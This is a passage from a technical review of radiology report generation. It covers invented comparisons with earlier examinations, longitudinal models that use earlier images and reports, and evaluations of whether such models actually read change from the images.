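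The decline does not prove that the method detects invented comparisons. GREEN counts a comparison found in only one of two reports as an error, so comparisons add directly to the uncertainty. Patients with many abnormalities probably also have more varied reports and more comparisons. If so, withholding the difficult reports would remove comparisons as a side effect. The method also does not change the remaining reports, so any comparisons in them stay.

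Filtering by repeated sampling can miss an invented comparison that the model produces consistently, because sampling measures how likely the model is to produce a wording, not whether evidence supports it. If training had made "unchanged" 95% likely in the effusion example, nearly all ten samples would contain it, and the comparison would look more reliable than a correct description of a faint opacity.

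A finer version of the method has a similar weakness. It scores each sentence's uncertainty as the average share of its RadGraph entities missing from the sampled reports. Suppose "small left effusion unchanged" has four entities, every sample contains the first three, and 90% contain "unchanged" somewhere. The uncertainty is then (1 − 0.9)/4 = 0.025, close to the minimum of zero, even if those samples apply "unchanged" to the heart rather than the effusion.

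The published results fit this concern. In RaDialog's reports, the most uncertain sentence was the least accurate 82.9% of the time, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the 59.1% figure to the model's confident errors. The 82.9% figure may be too high because, when RadGraph finds no entities in a sentence, their program gives it both the highest uncertainty and the lowest accuracy, so the two measures agree by design.

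*RadFlag* (Zhang, 2024) also samples several reports, at different levels of randomness. A language model then flags claims that the samples do not consistently support, so that they can be removed. An invented "unchanged" that appears consistently across the samples would pass this check too.

### Deleting comparisons from the finished report

Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the most uncertain sentences instead of withholding whole reports. Deleting 13% of sentences raised RadGraph precision from 0.215 to 0.229, lowered recall from 0.180 to 0.172, and left the combined score almost unchanged. They consider the method too coarse for practical use because one sentence often contains several findings.

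A more direct way to remove comparisons would be to run an editing program such as GILBERT on the generated report. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared their methods with this obvious baseline. In the first steering example, deleting only the comparison words would have kept the enlarged heart, the pacemaker leads and the sizes of both effusions, all of which steering removed.

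Such a filter has the same limits as editing training reports, but it has the advantage that the image and the model are still available. After deleting "heart size is stable", a program could prompt the model to describe the heart again without a comparison.

Blocking words during generation is riskier than deleting them afterwards. If a developer blocks only "unchanged" in the effusion example, its 42% probability goes to the other options in proportion to their own probabilities. The plain sentence rises from 30% to 52%, but "increased" also rises from 17.5% to 30% and "decreased" from 10.5% to 18%. An incomplete list of blocked words can therefore lead the model to report a false worsening where it would otherwise have reported false stability.

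### Newer decoding methods

Recent methods adjust the probability of each word as the model writes, mostly to make the text fit the image better. *CCD* uses a separate classifier to estimate the probability of 14 types of finding. It adds the likely findings to the prompt and uses the estimates to adjust the word probabilities. Writing a report then takes about 1.45 times as long. On MIMIC-CXR, with one frontal image per report, *CCD* raised MAIRA-2's RadGraph F1 from 16.2 to 19.0 out of 100.

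The F1 score for change words also rose, from 12.1 to 17.6. MAIRA-2 had no earlier image in this test and none of the 14 labels describes change, so the model could not have become better at detecting change. Replacing the classifier's estimates with random numbers still raised the score to 14.1. The score may have risen because more of the model's change words happened to match the radiologists', or because the model wrote fewer comparisons, if the score gives credit when neither report contains a change word. Counting the comparisons would show which explanation is right, but the paper does not report a count.

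*LEAD* (2026) also adjusts decoding, but is aimed at descriptions that contradict the image, which most invented comparisons do not.

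## Models that receive earlier images and reports

Editing, preference training and steering only suppress comparisons. Longitudinal models instead receive the earlier examination as images, text or both. In most published experiments, this added input raises quality scores modestly, and the earlier report contributes at least as much as the earlier image.

### What developers choose to include

Zhou and colleagues sort 20 systems by the kind of history they use. Twelve take both the earlier image and the earlier report, six take only the image, and two take only the report. An earlier report names findings that a model might miss in the image, and often gives their size. But it leaves out findings the radiologist thought too minor to mention, and its comparisons refer to a still older examination. The earlier image has neither problem, but the model has to interpret it.

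Most systems use only the previous examination, though STREAM uses the last two and HERGen uses up to five. Work on HIST-AID, which received an average of 11 reports and 13 images per patient, provides some support for using only the previous examination. That examination often helped, while older ones could mislead the model.

Two X-rays of the same patient rarely line up, because the patient may stand for one and lie in bed for the next, or breathe in less deeply. Registration software shifts and stretches one image to fit the other, but it can't align everything because an X-ray is a flat projection of a three-dimensional chest. *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* tested registration with an older image encoder on the task of judging whether an effusion had improved, stayed the same or worsened. Average accuracy across the three classes rose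 only from 62.3% to 63.0%. The paper's own model, BioViL-T, reached 67.0% without registration, but it had also been trained on pairs of images, so registration is not the only difference.

Developers must also decide which views to compare. Libra's developers kept only frontal images, which left 162,955 training samples. *CPVB-RG* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier image with the same view as the current one if one exists. Otherwise, it uses another view and adds a code that identifies that view.

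### BioViL-T: encoding two images together

BioViL-T (2023) combines the current and earlier images before any text is written:

1. A convolutional network converts each X-ray into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, each described by a list of numbers.
2. The model adds one code for the patch's position and another for whether it comes from the current or the earlier image.
3. A transformer lets every patch draw on every other patch in both images. A patch at the base of the left lung can therefore use the same area of the earlier image even if the patient has moved.
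4. The model keeps the transformer's output for the current image, which now contains information about change, and joins it to a description of the current image alone.

If there is no earlier image, the model skips the third step and uses a list of numbers it learned in training in place of the change information. The description of the current image stays the same.

The training set had 174,100 pairs of images and reports, and 118,800 of them (68%) came with an earlier image. The model learned to match images with their reports and to fill in hidden words. Its developers left earlier reports out of this stage because those reports could refer to still older examinations. They added the earlier reports when they trained the model to write reports, and put a separator between the old text and the new.

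The next table shows the results when the developers removed parts of the history. The second score, temporal entity matching, compares the words that describe change in the generated and reference reports.

| History available to BioViL-T | ROUGE-L | Temporal entity matching |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier image and report | 29.64 | 17.54 |
| Earlier report only | 29.35 | 16.30 |
| Earlier image only | 28.67 | 16.00 |
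| Neither | 27.78 | 13.65 |

Removing both the earlier image and the earlier report lowered ROUGE-L by 6% and the change score by 22%. The model achieved the remaining 78% of the change score by guessing. Restoring either input recovered more than half of the lost change score, so the image and the report contain some of the same information.

Another test in the same paper shows more directly where the earlier image helps. The developers hid single words in radiologists' reports and measured how much harder they were to predict without the earlier image. Words that describe change became clearly harder to predict, most of all "persist", "improving", "remains", "unchanged" and "residual". Removing the earlier image had no consistent effect on words for anatomy and other categories.

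### MAIRA-2: adding the history to the prompt

MAIRA-2 (2024) uses a language model to compare the current and earlier examinations. Its image encoder divides each X-ray into a 37-by-37 grid of patches and turns each patch into a token, giving 1,369 tokens per image. A small network converts these into a form that the language model can process. The prompt combines the current frontal and side views, the earlier frontal image, the earlier report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections of the current report. The developers leave out missing images and write "N/A" for missing text.

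This design has no component dedicated to subtracting or aligning images, so the language model has to learn from examples which tokens to compare. *MAIRA-2* lists 510,848 training examples from 226,077 patients, but only 26.5% of the examples include an earlier study.

To measure how much the earlier study and the comparison section helped, the developers trained another version of the model without them. On the MIMIC-CXR test samples that had an earlier study, this version did significantly worse than the original on every quality score.

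They also removed the two inputs separately. Removing the comparison section mainly reduced word overlap. Without the earlier study, the loss was larger in clinical scores such as CheXbert F1, which has no label for change. The earlier study therefore helped the model name current findings as well as describe what had changed.

This experiment removed the earlier image and the earlier report together, so it does not show which of them helped. The developers suspect that the model does not fully use the extra images and relies on shortcuts in the text instead. They suggest that other ways of adding images may work better than a longer prompt.

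### Subtracting one image from another

Several newer systems calculate the difference between the images before the language model starts writing. *Libra* (2024) places a module called the Temporal Alignment Connector between a frozen image encoder and the language model. One part gathers features, from fine detail to general appearance, from several layers of the encoder. The other part aligns the features of the two X-rays and adds their differences to the description of the current one. When there is no earlier X-ray, a dummy image takes its place.

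CPVB-RG shows how such a subtraction can work. In a transformer, each patch has a key, which determines how much attention it attracts, and a value, which is the content that attention collects. Xiang and colleagues subtract the earlier image's keys and values from the current ones:

K_diff = K_current − K_earlier

V_diff = V_current − V_earlier

Ribs that look the same in both images should mostly cancel out, while a growing opacity should leave a large difference. If the patient has turned slightly, however, a rib may fall in a neighbouring patch and look like a change. The model therefore calculates a second attention map from the average of the two sets of keys, which represents the anatomy they share. The output is

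(A_diff − λA_shared) V_diff

where A_diff and A_shared are the two attention maps and λ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second map is meant to reduce attention to anatomy that has not changed.

On MIMIC-CXR, CPVB-RG had a RadGraph F1 of 0.285, 0.009 higher than PriorRG, an earlier system with the same small text decoder. Both systems receive earlier examinations, so this result compares how the systems combine images and doesn't measure the benefit of having earlier ones.

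### TALON: choosing among several earlier images

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *TALON* that different earlier images are useful for different conclusions. An X-ray from three years ago can show that a scar is old, and one from last week can show that an effusion is new. TALON receives up to five earlier images from MIMIC-CXR, the time since each one, the indication and a list of findings from the most recent earlier report.

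The model first aligns each earlier image with the current one. It then gives each image two relevance scores, one for stability and one for change, and the scores of each kind add up to 1 across the images. Next, it reconstructs as much of the current image as it can from each earlier one. If V is the current image and Rₙ the reconstruction from earlier image n, the remainder is

Cₙ = V − Rₙ

The remainder should contain whatever the earlier image cannot explain, such as a new opacity. TALON weights the remainders by their relevance to change and combines them into a change signal. It also builds a stability signal from features the images share, and adds both signals to the description of the current image. Without earlier images, both signals are zero.

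| Version of TALON | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.525 | 0.305 | 0.431 |
| Change signal only | 0.522 | 0.307 | 0.431 |
| Stability signal only | 0.519 | 0.305 | 0.428 |
| Neither signal from earlier images | 0.514 | 0.292 | 0.428 |
| No earlier findings placed directly before the decoder | 0.512 | 0.292 | 0.406 |

Earlier images raised CheXbert F1 by 0.011 and RadGraph F1 by 0.013. In the last row, where the decoder no longer had direct access to the earlier findings, clinical scores fell by a similar amount and word overlap fell much more. The model still received the list of findings by another route, so the earlier report may contribute more than this drop suggests. None of these versions omits the earlier examination entirely.

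Giving TALON more than one earlier image made little difference. On 1,920 test samples with at least five earlier examinations, its CheXbert F1 was 0.548 with only the most recent earlier image and 0.553 with five. Its RadGraph F1 rose from 0.301 to 0.302. PriorRG, which uses one earlier examination, had a CheXbert F1 of 0.525 on patients with such long histories, so most of TALON's lead on these patients remained when it received only one earlier image.

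The relevance scores also contributed very little. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with equal weights for all earlier images, CheXbert F1 fell from 0.525 to 0.523 and RadGraph F1 did not change. The model benefits from earlier images, but there is only weak evidence that weighting them by relevance helps.

### TIM: treating two X-rays as a video

TIM (2026) separates the description of each image from the description of change. One branch encodes the earlier and current X-rays independently, while the other treats them as the first and last frames of a four-frame video. The two middle frames start as random numbers, and the model learns to use them to collect information about how the patient's condition developed. A language model then writes a report for each date.

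*TIM* used 92,374 training samples, all with an earlier examination. A baseline that encoded only the current image had a CheXbert F1 of 0.404. Adding the video branch raised it to 0.427. Writing both reports and training the two branches to match descriptions of disease and change then raised it to 0.483. The video branch alone accounted for less than a third of the total gain.

### Better comparisons or better findings?

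An earlier examination can improve a report by showing whether a finding has changed and by helping to identify what the finding is. One of TALON's published cases illustrates the help with identification. The patient had collapsed and scarred tissue at the base of the right lung, and the earlier X-rays were between 280 and 1,432 days old. PriorRG's report described a "new patchy opacity" that might be pneumonia, while TALON's described persistent changes and correctly mentioned scarring. TALON's developers chose this case, so it shows that such an improvement is possible but not how often it occurs.

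Scores for current findings and for change can be compared in two of the studies:

| Model | History removed or added | Current findings (CheXbert) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T | Single-image baseline → earlier image added | 29.3 → 30.2 | 13.8 → 16.0 |
| BioViL-T | Earlier image → earlier report added | 30.2 → 31.7 | 16.0 → 17.5 |
| TIM | Without → with the video branch | 0.404 → 0.427 | 0.78 → 0.82 |

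The two models' change scores measure different things, and the two TIM columns come from separate experiments in which the versions also differed in other ways. BioViL-T's single-image baseline also used an older encoder. Even so, the earlier image mainly helped BioViL-T with change, raising its score for change by 16% and its score for current findings by only 3%. The earlier report raised these scores by 9% and 5%, respectively.

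TIM's F1 also varied widely by kind of change. The complete system, including a later correction step, scored 0.91 for stable findings, 0.65 for improving ones and 0.35 for worsening ones. Its average is high mainly because most findings are stable. Without the video branch, the scores were 0.85, 0.52 and 0.30. The gain from adding it was smallest for worsening findings, which are often the most urgent news in a follow-up report.

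A higher score on some metrics, such as RadFact, could come from better detection or from better comparison with earlier images. RadFact, introduced with MAIRA-2, uses a language model to check whether each generated sentence follows from the reference report. If a model correctly reports a pneumothorax but misses that it has improved, RadFact can count the whole sentence as wrong.

One experiment found little benefit from earlier examinations. *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* trained a model on 76,398 examinations from an emergency department and repeated each test with ten training runs. The developers tried adding several kinds of patient data to the images:

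| Input | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | Average prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current images only | 30.10 | 24.54 | 272 |
| + one earlier examination | 30.98 | 24.71 | 603 |
| + two earlier examinations | 31.43 | 24.56 | 878 |
| + three earlier examinations | 30.73 | 24.50 | 1,134 |
| + indication | 32.78 | 25.01 | 280 |
| + indication, clinical history, triage data and medicines | 32.49 | 25.52 | 374 |
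| The same, with one earlier examination | 31.14 | 25.11 | 705 |

Adding a few words about the reason for the X-ray raised CheXbert F1 about three times as much as adding a whole earlier examination. When the prompt already included the other patient data, adding an earlier examination worsened the scores. The developers suspect that the model gives too little attention to each part of a long prompt, which would be a weakness of this design rather than of earlier examinations in general.

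These scores also do not measure whether a report's comparisons are accurate, which is what the earlier examination is most needed for. The version with the better scores received the other patient data but no earlier examination, and it still invented comparisons. One of its reports, printed in the paper, says that an opacity "has resolved from prior study" and that the heart is enlarged "as before".

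### How an earlier report can raise scores

Copying from the last report can lower a model's training loss and raise its test scores. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients had an effusion in their last report and 85 still have it. A model that copies "effusion" without using the new X-ray is right for 85 patients. If a model that uses only the image detects 75 of the 85, the copying model finds more effusions. But it is wrong about all 15 patients whose effusion has gone, for whom the new X-ray was most informative.

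Copying affects word-overlap scores even more, because it reproduces the radiologists' phrasing as well as their findings. This fits the results for TALON, whose BLEU-1 score fell more than its clinical scores when direct access to the earlier findings was removed. Sun and colleagues checked for excessive copying by counting four-word sequences that also occurred in the earlier report, and found that TALON repeated fewer than the radiologists did.

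That check rules out wholesale copying, but a model could still copy phrases that no longer apply. Radiologists repeat a phrase when they have seen that it still applies. A model could repeat fewer phrases overall and still choose them without using the image.

An earlier report is useful only if the model can distinguish what was true then from what it is writing now. When BioViL-T's developers removed the separator between the earlier report and the new one, the model's ROUGE-L score fell from 29.64 to 26.00, below the 27.78 it achieved with no history.

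An error in the earlier report can carry over in the same way. If the earlier report missed a small pneumothorax, a model that relies on that report may miss it too, or detect it and wrongly call it new. Researchers train and test these systems with earlier reports written by radiologists, so the published scores do not cover cases where a model drafted the earlier report.

In *TIM*, about 70% of the errors in the model's reports on earlier X-rays reappeared in its reports on the current ones. The model may have copied these errors, but the two X-rays look alike, so it may instead have made the same mistake twice. Errors could also pass from the current report to the earlier one, because the finished system receives its own report on the current X-ray when it writes about the earlier one.

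TIM compares its report on the earlier X-ray with the radiologist's, lists the findings it got wrong, and rewrites the current report with that list in the prompt. With all parts of this correction step, CheXbert F1 reached 0.511. The contribution of the list itself is less certain. The paper's table shows F1 rising from 0.453 to 0.487 when the model received the list, but its text gives the starting value as 0.483, which would make the gain only 0.004.

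### CT scans

CT adds another difficulty, because a scan consists of hundreds of slices and several organs may change in different directions. *ALTER* (Li, Liang and Li, 2026) divides the current chest scan into ten regions. For each region, its model retrieves the most relevant information from the earlier scan, subtracts it and passes a summary of the difference to the language model, which also receives the earlier report.

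Only 4,127 of the 24,126 scans used to train ALTER (17.1%) had an earlier scan. On the 260 validation scans that had one, ALTER raised ROUGE-L from 33.8 to 35.4 compared with a similar system without history, but BLEU-4 fell from 22.3 to 21.6. On the 1,304 validation scans without one, ROUGE-L rose from 37.8 to 42.8 and BLEU-4 from 25.8 to 29.2. ALTER switches off its comparison steps when there is no earlier scan, so most of the improvement cannot have come from comparing scans.

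The same problem affects a test of the regional design. Replacing the ten regional summaries of the earlier scan with a single average lowered ROUGE-L from 41.6 to 35.7 across all validation scans. Only 17% of those scans had history, so their scores would have had to drop by about 35 points, to roughly zero, to account for the whole 5.9-point fall. Other differences between the two trained models must explain most of it.

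### Missing and mismatched examinations

Every system needs a rule for patients without a usable earlier examination. The designs above handle this in different ways:

| Model | When there is no earlier examination |
|---|---|
| BioViL-T | Uses a learned substitute for the change information |
| MAIRA-2 | Omits the image and writes "N/A" for the text |
| Libra | Uses a dummy image |
| CPVB-RG | Uses a copy of the current image |
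| TALON | Sets the signals from earlier images to zero |
| ALTER | Switches off the comparison steps |

TIM's training data contained no such patients. CPVB-RG applies different learned calculations to the current and earlier images, so the copy produces a nonzero difference. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is further processing of the current image, not evidence of change.

Choosing the right earlier image can also be difficult. One visit can produce several X-rays, for example because the first cut off part of the lungs or showed the wrong part of the body. BioViL-T's developers used a separate model to select the image that best matched the report, which improved the classification of change by 0.68 percentage points. ALTER accepts only the scan immediately before the current one and does not look for an older one if that scan is missing. It also does not check whether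 the two scans cover the same part of the body, whether both used contrast dye or how much time passed between them.

Longer histories also take more computing time. In the emergency department study, three earlier examinations made the average prompt about four times as long. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so it makes about 17 times as many comparisons. ALTER avoids some of this extra computation by compressing each scan into 32 tokens. Its developers estimate that it needs 11% more time per report and 2.2 GB more memory than the system it builds on.

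### When the radiologist used an older image

A model that receives only the latest earlier X-ray can learn to describe changes incorrectly from a correct report. For example, a patient might have a large effusion in January, a small one on Monday and a moderate one on Tuesday. A radiologist who compares Tuesday's X-ray with January's writes that the effusion has decreased. But the model receives only Monday's and Tuesday's images, in which the effusion has grown, so training on this report teaches it to call growth a decrease.

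Zhou and colleagues include more than one earlier examination partly because some reports refer to several earlier images. In this example, TALON could use January's image if it was among the last five, but it would receive findings only from Monday's report. The comparison section could in principle identify the image that the radiologist used, but in MIMIC-CXR the date in that section is blank.

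## What longitudinal models write when no earlier examination is given

A longitudinal model often has no earlier examination to use, because the patient has never had one or the system could not retrieve it. It should then describe only the current image. In two experiments, training with patients' histories roughly halved the number of reports with invented comparisons when the history was missing. Rewriting the training reports to match the inputs brought the measured rate close to 1%.

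### Why a marked absence should teach silence

During training, a longitudinal model receives the history if the dataset has it, and otherwise a marker of its absence, such as "N/A". If the markers in the training data are accurate, the model can learn to write the plain sentence, without a comparison, when the marker is present, as the effusion example showed.

Zhou and colleagues note that developers may leave patients without earlier examinations out of the training set. The mark for a missing earlier examination then never appears in training, so the model can't learn from that set how to respond to it.

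In other training sets, the mark is often false. *LLM-RG4* gives the share of MIMIC-CXR training reports that contain comparisons even though the collection has no earlier report for the patient: 39.9% for examinations with one view, 27.1% for those with two, and about 31% overall. This direct count is more reliable than the earlier estimate of almost half.

If 31% of the effusion reports marked as lacking a history contain a comparison, sampling will produce one for 31% of such patients. Greedy decoding will produce none, because the plain sentence has a probability of 0.69 and "unchanged" only 0.19. But reports are probably mismarked more often for some images than for others. Among patients with several tubes, the share of reports with a comparison could exceed 62.5%, above which greedy decoding would write "unchanged".

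Even accurate marks may not prepare a model for cases where earlier X-rays exist but fail to load. Patients with several tubes have usually had earlier X-rays, so the training data includes few images of such patients without earlier ones to compare.

Developers could create more of these cases by withholding histories at random, but this teaches the model to invent comparisons unless they also change the reports. In the effusion example, 70 of 100 patients have an earlier X-ray. If developers withhold it for half of those 70, 65 reports are marked as lacking a history, and 35 of them (54%) contain a comparison.

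### The C-SRRG experiment

Kang, Lee and colleagues used the C-SRRG (contextualized structured radiology report generation) dataset to test the effect of training with context. The dataset combines reports from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, arranged under standard headings, with the context a radiologist would have had: extra views, the indication, the technique, the comparison section and earlier examinations. The prompt calls for a comparison only if earlier examinations are available.

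Researchers fine-tuned two versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google with 4 billion parameters. One version learned to write reports from a single image, and the other received context that included up to two earlier examinations. They tested both without any context and counted the reports that contained at least one of 33 comparison words or phrases.

| Section and test set | Reports | Trained without context | Trained with context |
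|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, validation | 976 | 15.0% | 7.2% |
| Findings, test | 1,459 | 28.5% | 13.3% |
| Findings, reviewed by radiologists | 233 | 21.0% | 9.0% |
| **Findings, all** | 2,668 | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression, validation | 1,505 | 41.9% | 24.2% |
| Impression, test | 2,219 | 45.6% | 27.0% |
| Impression, reviewed by radiologists | 231 | 39.8% | 25.1% |
| **Impression, all** | 3,955 | 43.8% | 25.8% |

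The share fell by 53% for findings and 41% for impressions, and it dropped clearly in every set. In one report, the version trained without context was given a single image but described the "interval placement" of a catheter and a "decreased" effusion.

A quarter of the impressions still contained a listed word after training with context. Some of these were probably false alarms, because the list includes "recent" and "developing", which can describe an operation or a suspected pneumonia. False alarms may also make the improvement look smaller than it was. If they made up 5 percentage points of both impression figures, the true rate would have fallen from 38.8% to 20.8%, a relative fall of 46%.

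The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the earlier examinations, because the other context could also have helped. For example, a model trained on many indications that include "evaluate interval change" may learn to link comparisons to that text rather than to the image.

Kang and colleagues measured how each kind of context affected quality, using an F1 score for agreement on clinical findings. On the test set, the score for findings sections rose from 40.6 with one view to 43.4 with all the context. The comparison section and earlier examinations together accounted for only 0.3 of that 2.8-point gain. For impressions, they accounted for 1.2 of 5.5 points. The researchers gave no similar breakdown for comparison words.

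The same F1 score shows whether the reduction in comparisons had a cost:

| Context in training | Context in testing | Findings F1, test set | Impression F1, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40.2 | 52.7 |
| Yes | No | 40.6 | 51.6 |
| No | Yes | 40.9 | 52.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 43.4 | 57.1 |

When tested without context, the two versions scored about the same. The version trained with context was 1.1 points worse on the test impressions but about 1.6 points better on the other two sets. Making fewer comparisons therefore did not consistently reduce accuracy. Adding context only in testing also made little difference, so the model had to be trained with context to use it.

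### The comparison section as a switch

*MAIRA-2* tests the effects of removing the earlier examination and the comparison section separately, whereas the C-SRRG experiment removed them together. It used 2,181 MIMIC-CXR samples, all with an earlier examination, and a language model to find reports with comparisons. It removed the inputs either in testing only or in both training and testing.

| Input removed | Removed only in testing | Removed in training and testing |
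|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | – |
| Earlier examination | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| Comparison section | 71.2% | 86.4% |
| Both | 38.6% | 75.8% |

When both inputs were missing, the model trained with them wrote comparisons in 38.6% of reports, about half the rate of the model that had never received either (75.8%). Kang and colleagues found a similar reduction with a different model and a different way of counting.

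When only the earlier examination was missing, 72.9% of reports still contained comparisons. The developers suggest that the model uses the comparison section to decide whether to describe change, and needs the earlier image to describe it correctly. The most dangerous failure may therefore occur when the request lists an earlier X-ray but the image does not arrive.

The training data probably encouraged this behaviour. About half of MAIRA-2's training samples came from USMix, which has no linked earlier examinations. If a USMix report's comparison section listed an earlier X-ray, the model learned to write comparisons without being given that X-ray.

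The risk also applies to newer systems that use both inputs. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a model that receives any available comparison text, along with the most recent earlier frontal X-ray and its report.

The wording of the mark may matter too. MAIRA-2 receives "N/A" when a report has no comparison section, but about a third of MIMIC-CXR reports lack that section, and some of them may still contain comparisons. Reports with the entry "No comparison available" rarely refer to earlier studies, so using that phrase in the prompt should suppress comparisons better than "N/A".

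Unlike the C-SRRG model, MAIRA-2 was less accurate when both inputs were removed only in testing than a model trained without them, with a CheXbert F1 of 35.8 compared with 39.3. CheXbert has no label for change, so the lower score suggests that MAIRA-2 had come to depend on the history to identify current findings.

### A copy of the current image

*Libra* fills the empty slot with a copy of the current X-ray. On its own, a copy could suggest that nothing has changed, so the model adds a learned set of numbers to its features to mark it as a placeholder. It multiplies this mark by

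((c + 1)/2)^(d^(1/4))

where c is the cosine similarity between the features of the two images and d is the size of the language model's hidden states. For Libra's language model d is 4,096, so the exponent is 8. An exact copy has a similarity of 1 and receives the full mark. An earlier image with a similarity of 0.8 receives 43% of it.

This creates a problem for stable patients. A real earlier X-ray with a similarity of 0.98 receives 92% of the mark and looks much like a placeholder. The report should read "unchanged" for the real image but contain no comparison for the placeholder. The model may still be able to tell them apart by the remaining differences, but the formula makes this harder.

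Removing the mark lowered the score for change words only slightly, from 26.63 to 26.58. *Libra* claims fewer invented comparisons and supports the claim with example reports rather than a count. In one example, the model described a new effusion without calling it new when it had no earlier image, but reported the change when it had one.

Libra's quality scores suggest that it may sometimes write comparisons even without earlier images. Its ROUGE-L score without them was 36.2, just half a point or so lower than with them. MAIRA-2's score also fell by half a point when only the earlier examination was removed, and it still wrote comparisons in most reports. When the comparison section was removed as well, MAIRA-2 wrote far fewer comparisons and its score fell by 11 points. Libra's prompt also includes the comparison section, which may have led it to keep writing comparisons too.

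### LLM-RG4: changing the report to match the inputs

LLM-RG4 is designed to address the false marks directly. It accepts one or two views, with or without an earlier report, but does not use the earlier image. Each input has a fixed place, which the model fills with zeros if that input is missing.

Its developers also rewrote the MIMIC-CXR training reports for each of the four combinations of inputs. The process has three steps:

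1. The classifier DiscBERT checks whether a report contains anything that its inputs cannot support.
2. If so, Llama 3 rewrites the report, and DiscBERT checks it again, for up to three rounds.
3. A program discards the example if the rewriting has changed the CheXbert labels of the impression.

Training reports keep their comparisons only when the model receives the earlier report. Among training reports without a history, the share with comparisons fell to 0.3% for both single-view and two-view examinations. The developers could also leave out the history from examinations that had one. This increased the number of single-view training examples without a history from 16,900 to 172,600, and gave the model many examples of patients whose history exists but is missing from the input.

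When LLM-RG4 wrote findings from a single view without a history, DiscBERT flagged 1.5% of its reports for unsupported content of any kind, including comparisons. DiscBERT flagged more than half of the reports from each of the six earlier models.

The rewritten reports seem to matter more than the model's design. The developers retrained CXRMate, an older model with a different architecture, on the same reports. When the models wrote findings and impressions from a single view without a history, DiscBERT flagged 1.0% of CXRMate's reports and 1.4% of LLM-RG4's. It flagged 73.7% of the reports from RadFM, a larger model that the developers did not retrain.

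These rates are probably too low, because DiscBERT also selected the training reports to be rewritten. A phrase it misses can stay in those reports and also go uncounted in the model's output. *LLM-RG4* prints two reports without a history for one patient, and both contain the word "residual", which can imply an earlier state. The indication may have justified the word by mentioning an operation.

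For every combination, a single model trained for all four had a higher CheXbert F1 than separate models, by 0.010 to 0.032.

### Silence when there is something to compare

A model can also avoid invented comparisons by never comparing anything. DiscBERT's rate of unsupported content would not reveal this, because it does not count missing comparisons. A fair test needs the share of reports that contain comparisons, measured both with and without the history.

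MAIRA-2 wrote comparisons in 85.6% of its reports when given all inputs, and in 38.6% for the same patients without the earlier examination and comparison section. The radiologists wrote comparisons in 91.8% of their reports on these patients. Even with all inputs, the model therefore made no comparison in at least 6% of the cases where the radiologist had made one.

Rewriting the training reports could make this error more common. Among LLM-RG4's single-view training examples with an earlier report, 77% contain a comparison, down from 91% before rewriting. Part of the drop comes from adding examinations that originally had two views, whose reports contain fewer comparisons. But combining the two original groups would give about 85%, so rewriting probably also removed some comparisons that the earlier report could support.

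Long histories can cause a more obvious failure. When Kang and colleagues gave the full context to CheXagent-3B, a smaller model, many of its impressions shrank to a single word, such as "Pneumothorax", or a stock phrase. Its F1 on the test set fell from 54.3 to 46.0. Counting comparison words would wrongly suggest that the reports had improved.

A model that writes comparisons only when it has an earlier report can still get them wrong. *LLM-RG4* prints a case in which the patient had chest tubes on the right and the radiologist saw less opacity at the base of that lung than before. The model described the opacity without an explicit comparison when it was not given the earlier report. When it was given the report, it wrote that the opacity was there "again" but did not mention that it had decreased.

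## Whether longitudinal models read change from the images

A longitudinal model can write "the effusion has decreased" without comparing the two X-rays. Researchers test whether it compared them by reversing the order of the images, substituting another patient's images or withholding the earlier report, then checking whether the output changes as it should.

### Both images, but always "stable"

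In *TRACE*, Aranya and Desai (2026) trained a model to compare two chest X-rays and write a sentence such as "Interval worsening of pneumothorax", with the coordinates of a box around the affected area. An encoder processes each X-ray separately, and a language model receives both results. They also trained one version that received only the later X-ray and another that received both but learned from sentences without coordinates.

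| Version | Correct on change | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both images, with locations | 48.0% | 0.260 |
| Both images, without locations | 43.8% | 0.240 |
| Current image only, with locations | 43.8% | 0.051 |

The last two versions have the same accuracy because both answered "stable" for all 22,553 test samples, 43.8% of which were stable. The second version had both X-rays but did not use them to judge change, yet it kept 92% of the full model's BLEU-4 score. The full model was only 4.2 percentage points more accurate than always answering "stable".

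Aranya and Desai conclude that a model can detect change only if it also learns to locate findings, but another of their results fits this poorly. When they replaced the language model Vicuna-7B with Mistral-7B, the share of boxes in the right place fell from 90.2% to 54.5%. Yet the share of worsened findings that the model recognised rose from 37.5% to 73.6%, and the share of improved findings rose from 26.3% to 57.9%. The Mistral version recognised far fewer stable findings, which lowered its overall accuracy to 45.0%. But it was better at telling the three classes apart, averaging 49.1% across them, compared with 43.7% for the Vicuna version and the 33.3% that a constant answer would score.

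Radiologists' judgements of image pairs are a stricter test than labels taken from reports. For *CheXTemporal* (2026), seven radiologists compared pairs of X-rays from 197 patients and labelled 1,787 findings as new, worse, stable, improved or resolved. The study then tested six existing models that match images with text. Without any training for the task, each model compared an image pair with sentences for the five labels and chose the closest match.

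BioViL-T did best, with 27.4% correct, but answering "stable" every time would have scored 36.6%. Unlike the models in *TRACE*, BioViL-T rarely answered "stable", and it correctly classified 58% of worsened findings but only 10% of stable ones. This test method does not account for how common each answer is, which a report generator learns from its training reports.

BioViL-T scored 27.8% averaged over the five labels, compared with 20% for a constant answer, so it detected some change. But BioViL, an older model trained on single images, scored 26.8% when the researchers subtracted its description of one image from its description of the other. Training on pairs of images therefore added very little on this test.

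### What reversing the images reveals

If a finding worsened between two X-rays, it should appear to improve when a model receives them in the opposite order. Suppose a finding is stable in 50 of 100 patients, worse in 30 and better in 20. The next table shows how often different strategies would be correct.

| How the model answers | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both images correctly | 100% | 100% |
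| Copies the correct answer from a text | 100% | 50% |
| Always "stable" | 50% | 50% |
| Always "worse" | 30% | 20% |

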